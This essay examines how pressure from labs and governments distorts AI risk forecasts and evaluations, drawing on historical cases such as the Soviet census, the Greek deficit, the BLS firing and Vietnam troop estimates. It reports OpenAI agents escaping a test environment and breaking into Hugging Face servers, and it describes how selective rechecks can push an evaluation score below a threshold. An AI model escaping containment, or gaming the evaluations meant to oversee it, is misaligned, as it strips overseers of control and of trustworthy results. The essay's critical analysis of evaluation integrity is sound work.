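# How political and institutional pressure distorts forecasts and evaluations of AI risk

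## How pressure can enter a forecast or an evaluation

A forecast is a stated expectation about a future event or quantity, such as the year in which AI systems will first do most office work unsupervised. An evaluation is a test, or a judgment based on tests, of what an existing system can do or how dangerous it is. Companies rely on both to decide whether to release a model, and governments rely on them to decide whether to restrict one. Most of the people who produce them work for or depend on someone who would prefer one answer to another. Government statisticians, intelligence analysts, auditors and drug-trial investigators have worked in that position for generations. There is a long record of how it affected their conclusions, but the record for AI covers only a few years.

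### Who reports on AI risk

The labs that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of the testing themselves. A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The system card released with each model reports the tests of ability and safety. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, internal teams typically carry out both stages of a framework's assessment. They measure what the model can do, then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may supplement either stage. The lab pays the internal testers, and they answer to its management, which also decides on the launch.

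The US government's AI tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026, and its current name includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". It has $10 million a year and relies on labs to cooperate voluntarily. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

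Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their public release. The labs allow this voluntarily, since the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In the European Union, by contrast, draft rules under the AI Act would spell out the European Commission's right to inspect a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and to have every level of access that the company's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that favours the change.

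Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the lab that test its models or review its safety claims. The most often mentioned is METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Transluce, another evaluator, accepts gifts from labs' employees under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. However an evaluator is funded, the lab decides whether to give it access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of an employee, and that METR would publish the results. The Federation of American Scientists says in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely on company-produced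 evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the two government institutes also evaluate models, but they too can see an unreleased model only if its owner agrees.

Independent forecasters include academics, research nonprofits and amateurs on prediction sites. They answer to an employer, a grant-maker or their readers, and they can publish without a lab's permission. But they need measurements to extrapolate from, and few make their own. METR's appeal for donors, *Why donate?*, describes some of the group's research as central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts. Pressure on an evaluator can therefore affect a forecast even if nobody pressured the forecaster.

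### Six steps from evidence to conclusion

To produce a forecast or an evaluation, somebody has to choose a question and a method, gather data, interpret the data, write up the conclusion and release it. A hypothetical case shows how pressure could affect each step. Suppose an outside evaluator is testing an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons, a subject that UK AISI lists among its testing priorities. The lab plans to launch the model in three weeks. The lab's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that answers at least 60% of a set of expert questions correctly, and adding them would delay the launch by months.

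The team could ask whether the model knows the facts a weapon-maker would need, or whether it would get an untrained person further than a search engine would. A model can look alarming on one question and harmless on the other. If the lab offers access for only one of them, it partly determines the result before anyone runs a test, even though every statement in the eventual report can still be accurate.

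Suppose the team settles on 100 written questions. It must still decide how many attempts the model gets at each, whether to test a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and how long to search for the phrasing that draws out the best answers. Testers who stop early will tend to find less, so a lab that wants a low score doesn't need to dispute the method if it can cut the testing time from three weeks to three days. Outsiders can object to such choices only if they can see them. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 and had still not released it the following month.

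The model gets 62 of the 100 questions right, which puts it over the threshold. The lab's scientists check those 62 questions for ambiguity, but nobody checks the 38 that the model got wrong. The scientists correctly identify eight ambiguous questions, and the evaluator removes them. The score is now 54 out of 92, or 58.7%, and the launch can go ahead.

Even a score that nobody has altered needs interpreting, because a written test does not measure what a novice could do in a laboratory. Real assessments leave at least as much room for interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. Evaluators in that position can choose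 the milder interpretation without breaking any professional rules.

Pressure has even more room to influence how results are worded. An evaluator could describe the same results as "The model would probably help a novice with several of the steps" or "We found no conclusive evidence that the model enables a novice to build a weapon." A minister or a journalist would get opposite impressions from the two sentences.

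Pressure can also enter at the final stage, in decisions about whether to publish the results, whether to do so before or after the launch, and how much to cut. In the assessment just mentioned, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The argument for secrecy is stronger in the biological case, since a list of the questions that the model answered correctly might help someone who wants to cause harm. But when there is a good reason for secrecy, readers cannot tell whether a cut hides dangerous information or something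 embarrassing.

### What counts as distortion

Distortion is the difference between the published conclusion and the one the same analysts would have reached on the same evidence without pressure. This definition excludes differences caused by a change of analysts or evidence.

Honest errors don't count as distortion by pressure because they would have occurred without it. If a typo in the answer key marks three correct answers as wrong, the score is too low, but it would be just as low if no one cared about the result. Errors made under pressure also tend to favour the same side, and there is no reason to expect that of honest errors.

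The phrase "the same analysts" means that analysts' prior beliefs do not count as distortion. A biologist who has thought for ten years that AI will make pandemics easier to start will read 62% as a warning, whoever funds the work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about catastrophic AI is common. The ties to companies could be a source of pressure. The complaint about effective altruism is mainly about prior belief, and METR's reply that it takes no funding from the leading labs does not address it. This definition of distortion leaves out one way a lab can get the conclusion it wants, which is to pick an evaluator already known for relaxed views, who would have reached that conclusion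 anyway.

Superiors also correct weak work, and they should. A manager who sends back a draft because the team never compared the model with a search engine may completely change the draft's conclusion. This is legitimate because the objection concerns the work and would have applied even if the draft had reached the opposite conclusion. The analysts would have fixed the flaw on their own if they had noticed it.

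That standard is harder to apply to a manager who asks for a recheck only when the result is bad. Each recheck may be sound, and each correction real, as with the eight ambiguous questions. But if somebody had checked the other 38 with the same care and found five more ambiguous ones, the score would have been 54 out of 87, or 62.1%, almost exactly where it started. The same thing happens with repeated tests. A model right on the threshold will score above it about half the time. If the manager orders a fresh run whenever that happens, and accepts the second result, the chance of reporting a score above the threshold falls to a quarter. With up to two fresh runs, it falls to an eighth. The manager may sincerely believe that surprising results deserve a second look, but the rechecks still distort the evaluation if the analysts, left alone, would have rechecked both kinds of result or neither.

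A distorted conclusion can still turn out to be true, because distortion is a fault in how the conclusion was reached. Suppose a team believes a model is dangerous, but its director makes it write the opposite, and a later trial with real novices shows that the model gave them no useful help. The published conclusion was correct, but it was still distorted, because it differed from the one the team had drawn from its evidence and the director had no better evidence to offer. Later events therefore cannot show whether a conclusion was distorted. If the team had privately thought the model harmless from the start, the director's order would have been pressure without distortion, because the team would have written the same conclusion anyway.

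A budget cut that leaves no staff to run the test is the hardest of the three cases to classify, because without an evaluation there is no conclusion to compare with anything. If the agency announces that it has "no evidence of dangerous capability", the announcement is distorted, since analysts free of pressure would have written that they had not tested. If the agency writes "not tested", nothing is distorted, however much the public has lost and even if somebody made the cut in order to stop the test. Pressure that succeeds in this way leaves no false statement, so anyone who studies only published conclusions will miss it.

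### Direct and indirect pressure

Direct pressure is an order, threat, dismissal or reward meant to obtain a particular conclusion. Pressure is indirect when analysts adjust their conclusions to what they expect superiors or clients to want, without being told. Direct pressure may leave evidence, such as a memo or a witness, but indirect pressure may leave none, and the analysts may not notice it themselves.

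METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has described its own experience of the second kind of pressure. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to a good deal of confidential information. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact what they had supplied, and they could withdraw without any announcement before approving the use of their information. METR writes that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. For that reason, it allowed companies to withdraw unannounced and set a fairly high bar for which redactions it would contest. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor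 particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR does not describe any lab asking for a kinder report. It stands by its conclusions, which amounts to admitting the pressure but denying that it distorted the main findings. That may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check, because they cannot see the report METR would have written if it had not needed the labs' goodwill.

The same incentive can influence an evaluator whether or not the company applies pressure. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the evaluators' own independence standard, describes a hypothetical evaluator who receives a job offer from the company he is assessing. He fears that anything short of a glowing report will lose him both the job and any later invitation to evaluate. The offer is direct pressure if the company means it as a reward for a good report, but the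 evaluator can fear not being asked back even if the company does nothing.

Governments can also cut off an evaluator's access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked labs to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access after 17 days. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. On that account, the request was not aimed at any British finding, so it was not direct pressure in the sense defined here. But it showed the institute's staff how quickly they could lose access. If they now write more cautiously as a result, that would be indirect pressure, but nobody has publicly answered whether they do.

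Most of these examples involve understating danger, because a lab with a launch date is the easiest source of pressure to picture. Pressure can also lead to overstating it. A charity whose donors fear AI, or an agency that wants a larger budget, may have reason to prefer an alarming result. A lab can want the same model to score high for ability and low for danger; Curi notes that parts of today's testing grew out of efforts to market new models. In the invented evaluation, a funder who wanted an alarming result could have had the team remove only the five ambiguous questions that the model got wrong. The score would then have been 62 out of 95, or 65.3%, and each deletion would have been justified because the question was ambiguous.

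## Threats and dismissals, and whether legal protection stops them

On the night of 6 January 1937, Soviet census takers counted about 162 million people. Stalin had claimed a population of 168 million three years earlier, and his officials expected the new total to be well over 170 million. The famine of 1932–33, which the government did not admit, explained much of the gap. In September the government annulled the census and locked away the results. The authorities arrested the organisers and shot several of them, including Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical administration. A new census in January 1939 produced a total of 170 million. Stalin announced this figure in March, before the statisticians had finished processing the forms, and demographers who later worked in the archives judged it too high.

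Getting rid of an analyst removes one person's judgment, but it also lets the superior choose a successor and shows everyone who stays what happened to the person who gave the last answer. The statisticians of 1939, for example, did not have to be told what total to find. Colleagues who stay distort the conclusion when they write more cautiously than their evidence warrants, whereas appointing a successor who sincerely holds the convenient view is not distortion in the strict sense. These effects need different remedies. A guaranteed term for the chief stops a superior from choosing a new one early, but it does little for a junior analyst on a renewable contract.

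### The Greek deficit

In spring 2009 the Greek government told Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, to expect a budget deficit of 3.7% of GDP that year. In October, after an election, a new government raised the estimate to 12.5%. In a report the following January, the European Commission blamed poor methods and deliberate misreporting, and described a statistical service exposed to political pressure. Greece could no longer borrow at rates it could afford. In May 2010 the eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it €110 billion in return for deep spending cuts.

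Parliament had meanwhile replaced the old statistical service, which belonged to the finance ministry, with an independent authority called ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent two decades at the IMF, became its head in August 2010. His staff applied EU accounting rules that counted some loss-making state companies as part of the government, and in November ELSTAT reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4%. Eurostat had repeatedly attached reservations to Greek data in the preceding years, but it accepted this figure without reservations and continued to accept ELSTAT's figures for the rest of Georgiou's five-year term.

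In 2011 ELSTAT board member Zoe Georganta said that Georgiou had inflated the deficit, and politicians on both left and right accused him of doing it to justify austerity. The dates do not fit the accusation well, because Greece had accepted the loan and its conditions six months before ELSTAT published the 15.4% estimate, and the estimate had already reached 13.6% before Georgiou arrived. Prosecutors still charged him in 2013 with felonies that carried a possible life sentence. Judges moved to drop the case more than once, and more senior prosecutors revived it each time, until it collapsed in 2019.

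In 2017 an appeals court convicted Georgiou on another charge, breach of duty, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence because he had sent the 2010 figures to Eurostat without putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. The prosecution argued that Greek law made the board responsible for the authority's decisions. Georgiou answered that the European Statistics Code of Practice leaves methods and the timing of publication to the head of a statistical office alone. The code's approach is better, because a deficit figure should depend on measurement rather than a board's vote. Greece's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because the Supreme Court had not explained why it ignored his request to refer the question of EU law to the EU's own court. The Strasbourg court did not rule on the deficit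 or on whether he should have asked the board.

Greek law therefore did very little to protect Georgiou. ELSTAT's independence and his fixed term kept ministers from dismissing him, and he served all five years, but neither protected him from prosecution. His figures still survived, because Greece could not change them on its own. It had to report them to Eurostat under written rules that other countries also followed, and Eurostat could refuse a revision that broke them. The lenders were also using the figures to decide on their next payment. Georgiou's successors at ELSTAT kept the method, and later revisions have left the 2009 deficit at about 15% of GDP.

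Outside review was not enough by itself, since Eurostat had also been reviewing Greek data before 2009 and its reservations had not stopped the misreporting. In 2005 the member states refused to give Eurostat stronger powers to inspect national accounts at the source. They agreed only in the summer of 2010, a few months before Eurostat accepted Georgiou's first figures. We also can't tell from the survival of the 15.4% figure how the trials affected the people still working at ELSTAT. Anyone there who had to decide whether another state company belonged in the deficit knew that the last such decision had led to the trials.

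### The US jobs figures

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Monthly estimates change mainly because some employers answer the survey late. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him look bad, and that McEntarfer had faked job growth before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. His evidence was an overstatement of 818,000 jobs that the bureau itself had announced in August 2024, more than two months before the vote, when the news could only hurt Harris. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, defended the dismissal by saying that Trump wanted "his own people there" so that the figures would be more reliable.

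*The Value of Reliable Statistics*, a working paper by Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), states that the administration never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence. The paper tries to estimate the economic cost of the episode, starting from an index of economic policy uncertainty that counts newspaper articles containing certain words. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal (25 to 31 July) and 378.0 in the week that began with it (1 to 7 August), a rise of 126.8 points. Only four of the 481 other employment releases since 1985 were accompanied by a larger rise.

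Some of that rise had other causes. The downward revisions were themselves alarming, so Bloom and colleagues estimated their effect from past releases and subtracted it, which left 118.4 points. Federal Reserve governor Adriana Kugler also announced her resignation that afternoon. To isolate the effect of the dismissal, the economists searched Google News for articles from that week that mentioned "uncertainty". They found 253, of which 47 (18.6%) also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS, so they attributed 18.6% of the 118.4 points, or 22 points, to the dismissal.

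To get from points to dollars they relied on a 2016 study of the same index, in which a 90-point rise over a month went with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. They assumed that GDP falls by the same percentage and that the rise lasted one week:

(22 ÷ 90) × 1.1% × (12 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.06% of GDP, or $19.3 billion.

The bureau's annual budget is $704 million, so the ratio is about 27, which the paper rounds to "about $25 for every $1" of spending on the agency.

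The direction of the result is plausible, but the amount could easily be four times too high or too low. If the economists split the rise between McEntarfer and Kugler alone, by how many articles named each, McEntarfer's share is 70% and the loss is $73 billion. If they assume the rise lasted a month, their own preferred share gives a loss of $84 billion. The estimate could also be too high, because an article that mentions both "uncertainty" and the BLS may be about the bad jobs report and not the dismissal. Trump also announced new tariffs on dozens of countries on the evening of 31 July, which must account for a good part of that week's uncertainty, and counting search results is a crude way to remove their effect. The ratio of 25 to 1 is weaker still, because it compares the cost of a small loss of trust with the bureau's whole budget and so cannot show what another dollar of funding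 would buy. It is also relevant that Erica Groshen ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017 and that Nicholas Bloom helped create the index.

The $19.3 billion figure, which may not be reliable, is an estimate of damage from lost trust. It assumes no distortion of the data, and there is no sign of any. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm dozens of nominees together, including Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the BLS in 2015 (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026). In the year between McEntarfer's firing and the vote, the bureau reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation. A few hours before the vote, it published the largest downward revisions since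 those that led to her firing.

Matsumoto told senators that the bureau would change its methods only with the approval of career staff and after announcing the change. Groshen said he made her "much less worried" than Antoni had. But the bureau he took over had lost many of its experienced staff in the federal layoffs and resignations of 2025, and more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. If its estimates get worse, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the cause is political pressure or a shortage of economists.

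### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. In July a group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, another safety group, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. METR's report on the incident came out in late August, so the dismissals could affect only later work.

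OpenAI said that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo that the company shared with NPR contains the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

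The Wall Street Journal reported a more detailed version, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises. In September, an article described the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model whose reasoning was said to be harder for humans to read. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in those chats.

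The researchers deny leaking anything to the press or other outsiders. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes a separate account of the dismissal from each of them. Korbak says the only reason he heard was the way he communicated with METR, and that he never received it in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had received access to the inbox for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that it never did.

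OpenAI has not published the rules it believes the researchers broke, the information it believes they passed on, or the dates. METR declined to comment. The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. Their letter also cites a New York Times report about two other employees who, months before the break-in, had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If accurate, this shows the pressure a safety worker at OpenAI could face, but it does not show why these three lost their jobs.

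### Retaliation or enforcement

Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish retaliation from ordinary rule enforcement, because a company that wants to dismiss a critic can often find a rule the critic has broken. The most helpful evidence would be how OpenAI treats other employees who use disappearing messages to discuss confidential products with friends at other companies. If it has dismissed them too, it was applying a policy, but if they kept their jobs, the policy does not explain why OpenAI singled out these three.

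If the Journal is right, the inquiry began with a leak and not with a complaint about safety, which favours OpenAI. But the company has not publicly identified any of the three as the source of the article. Its case would be stronger if it had put its reasons in writing at the time and kept to them since. The researchers say it did neither, and the reasons they report (METR, outside groups, an inbox) do not match the one in the press (Greenblatt), though different people may have broken different rules. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, since an IT department normally keeps requests to remove access, but a record of the request would not show whether she read mail she should not have read. The Signal chats may never settle anything, because the messages are gone and people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as for leaking secrets.

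Both explanations could be true. OpenAI may have found real violations and pursued them harder than it would have in a team that caused it less trouble. A court would then have to ask whether OpenAI would have dismissed the same people for the same conduct if they had never spoken to METR.

Colleagues will draw their own conclusions from the firings before any court rules on them. Someone at OpenAI answering an evaluator's question knows that three people who dealt with outside groups lost their jobs, but cannot know exactly what they did, so the safe response is to say less. The researchers made this point in their letter to the company, and it holds even if OpenAI was fully justified. The company could limit the effect by stating precisely which conduct it punished, though it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise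 awkward questions*, argues that the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR and Redwood published a report on this incident only because OpenAI had let them see its records.

### What legal protection there is

McEntarfer had more than two years left in her four-year term. The term did not protect her from dismissal, because under the statute a commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed". A fixed term of this kind means that a new president does not automatically get a new commissioner, but it does not stop a president from replacing the current one.

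Removal protection goes further by allowing dismissal only for causes listed in the law. Congress gave it to members of the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1935. Trump dismissed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without citing any of the listed causes. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, which it decided in 2026. She was out of office throughout, apart from a few days after the lower courts' orders. For a statistician or a tester, such a delay is nearly as bad as losing the case, because a successor signs the reports in the meantime. The administration argued that a president must be free to remove the people who run executive agencies. The same argument would apply to a law that gave a protected term to the director of the Commerce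 Department's AI testing centre.

Staff have had stronger protection from dismissal than the heads of their agencies, but that protection is weakening. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees, most of them career staff who work on policy, into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, where they would be easier to dismiss. Groshen told Mutikani that the people who produce statistics do not make policy, and that she fears the government will ignore the difference. Weaker protection for these staff could matter more than who runs the BLS, because they calculate the figures.

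Employees of AI companies depend on whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put almost $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

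Even where a law applies, retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in her dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and a court might also find it difficult.

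Since January 2026, California law has forbidden developers of the most advanced AI models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, even if the danger breaks no law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, which partly solves the problem of proof. But as Winshell found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments to the bill narrowed the group it protects. The law now mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents.

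Korbak and Balesni might well belong to that group, but the California law's protection also depends on whom they were talking to. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and managers inside the company. It does not mention nonprofit evaluators, so a conversation with METR or a researcher at Redwood would probably fall outside it, even if the subject was a catastrophic danger. A reasonable argument for that limit is that a company cannot keep secrets if its staff may share them with any outside group they trust. A law could meet that objection by protecting only conversations with an evaluator the company has brought in.

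In August 2026, Congress was still debating its first federal whistleblower law for AI staff. The following month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI asked its chief executive to promise not to fire people who share safety information, but the company would face no consequences for breaking such a promise.

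The way the BLS works probably protects its figures more than any of these laws do. Its payroll survey collects answers from roughly 120,000 employers, and dozens of people process them by published methods on a fixed schedule. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term, pointed out after McEntarfer's dismissal that a commissioner does not see the numbers until the staff have finished them. Replacing the commissioner therefore does not by itself change the figures, and a new commissioner who wanted to change them would have to involve many people, any of whom could tell a reporter.

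A government can get around this by replacing the people who run the calculation, as Argentina's did with its price index in 2007. It can also refuse to publish. Hundreds of thousands of people helped count the Soviet population in 1937, which made the total hard to falsify in secret, and Stalin suppressed it instead. Routine production works best when people would notice a missing figure as readily as a false one. In the United States, for example, thousands of traders wait for the jobs report on a scheduled morning each month.

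Most AI evaluations have none of these advantages. A handful of people may do the work once, on a model that few others can use and with evidence that the lab keeps confidential. Nobody outside the lab expects the result on a particular date. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, it removed the main technical link between the company and its outside investigators, and METR could then get access to the records only if OpenAI chose to provide it.

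## Analysts who adjust before anyone asks

Few intelligence analysts receive an order to change a conclusion. Paul Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, argues in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) that open pressure makes up only a small proportion of the cases in which politics affects intelligence. He thinks analysts find such pressure fairly easy to resist, because any reasonable observer would take their side. Far more often, they know without being told what their superiors would like to hear.

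Scholars call the result politicisation, but they define it differently. Joshua Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defines it as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences. Leaders do this directly when they use rewards or threats to change a particular conclusion, and indirectly when they send tacit signals about the answer they want. Pillar's broader definition includes cases where officials mislead the public with accurate intelligence, and it requires no signal, since an analyst can learn a president's aims from a newspaper. Richard Betts (2025), in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization*, describes the norm against politicisation as a ban on smuggling political opinions into the analysis of facts, which would cover the analysts' own opinions too. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures,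 proposed a test instead: if politics explains what analysts write, their assessments should move towards what the government wants.

### How a known preference changes a report

Analysts learn what their superiors want from meetings and from how earlier papers were received, but mostly, according to Pillar, from public statements that any citizen can follow. An analyst who displeases a senior official can receive a cutting remark, get a reputation for not being a team player or lose a seat at the next meeting. A compliment from a senior official is good for an analyst's career, and officials mostly compliment papers that help them.

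Managers feel this pressure most because they face the officials in person. They ask harder questions about a draft that will cause trouble, demand more proof and send it back more often, much as NASA's managers treated engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch. In early 1963 the CIA's director, John McCone, received a draft estimate that was gloomy about the war in Vietnam. His standing with President Kennedy had already suffered because, a few months earlier, the intelligence agencies had judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. McCone told the analysts to heed the views of more optimistic officials, and they revised the draft. He apologised when events supported the original version. Few managers apologise, and analysts who have had drafts sent back several times learn to soften them before submitting them, or to write about something else.

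Small changes can add up to a reversal. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a programme is failing, and four reviewers each lower the figure by five points, which is well within the range of honest disagreement. The final text puts the chance at 40%, so "probably failing" has become "probably not failing", yet each reviewer could truthfully deny having reversed the analyst's judgment. Caveats are especially easy to lose in this way, because summaries have to leave something out and a busy reader seems least likely to miss a qualification.

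It also takes less pressure to sway analysts when the evidence is weak. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from confused intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for a second time. One of the agency's historians later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to announce an attack, the analysts reported one, and later research suggests there was none.

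Officials can bias the overall picture by asking the same question repeatedly, even if this doesn't affect any individual answer. Pillar gives the example of the Bush administration's requests for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Each reply may have been accurate, but a president who receives a thick file can easily forget that his own repeated requests made it thick.

### The ceiling of 300,000

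In 1967 the US military command in Saigon (MACV) maintained that it was fighting just under 300,000 enemy troops. It also predicted the enemy would soon be losing men faster than it could replace them. CIA analysts thought the command was leaving out a large part of the enemy. Harold Ford's CIA history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), reconstructs the dispute from the agency's files. Ford had worked on Vietnam for the CIA in the 1960s and generally sides with its analysts, but he is hard on its leaders.

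The disagreement was mainly about irregulars, such as guerrillas and part-time village defence forces. MACV put them at 100,000 to 120,000 and had hardly updated the figure in years. The CIA's estimators thought there might be 300,000, which would bring the enemy's total strength to around half a million. In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned in a cable that counting the self-defence forces would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw the wrong conclusion from the increase. He recommended leaving those forces out. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the command's count, told a CIA analyst privately that he shared the agency's estimate of 500,000 but had to keep his count under 300,000.

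CIA director Richard Helms wanted a single agreed figure for a national estimate, so in September he sent his adviser on Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to get one. Carver cabled back that the commander, General William Westmoreland, had evidently given instructions "tantamount to direct order" to keep the total below the ceiling. After three days of angry meetings, Carver gave way. The agreement put the enemy's forces at 249,000, listed 85,000 political cadres separately and gave no number for the self-defence forces and other irregulars outside the guerrilla units.

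Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered the retreat. Robert Komer, a senior official in Saigon who had been urging Carver to back off, and Sam Adams, the CIA's most persistent researcher on the subject, both said he did. Carver denied receiving any orders. Helms could not recall sending any, but said in 1992 that Carver "already knew my basic views", one of which was that it did not matter which figures the two sides agreed on. If Carver and Helms were right, the pressure on Carver, the CIA's negotiator, was indirect, unlike the direct pressure on the military's analysts. Ford suggests that Helms was saving his influence for a more important argument with the military, over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working. METR made a similar calculation when it decided which of the labs' redactions to contest.

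The finished estimate, dated 13 November 1967, put enemy strength at no more than 208,000 regulars and guerrillas. The previous year's estimate was 285,000 to 305,000. Much of the apparent drop came from a change in which groups were counted. The text explained this and stated that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater, but only many pages after the table that senior readers would remember. A week later Westmoreland told reporters in Washington that the enemy was "certainly losing". At the end of January the enemy attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

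Some CIA officials defended the compromise. R. Jack Smith, the agency's head of analysis, thought the evidence for the higher figure was "spongy", and Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that the lower figure had been about right. The evidence on irregulars was weak, and an honest estimate might have given a very wide range. But the ceiling was set for political reasons, as Hawkins and his former superior later testified, and not because the evidence was weak. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the ceiling in the Saigon meetings, admitted afterwards that he had never believed it. Without pressure, the same officers would therefore have given a different figure from the one published.

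Few cases of distortion are as well documented as this one, though the evidence took many years to emerge. Adams published his accusations in 1975. Westmoreland later sued CBS for libel over a documentary on the subject, and the historian Edwin Moïse says the trial of 1984–85 brought out a huge amount of information.

### The Iraq estimate

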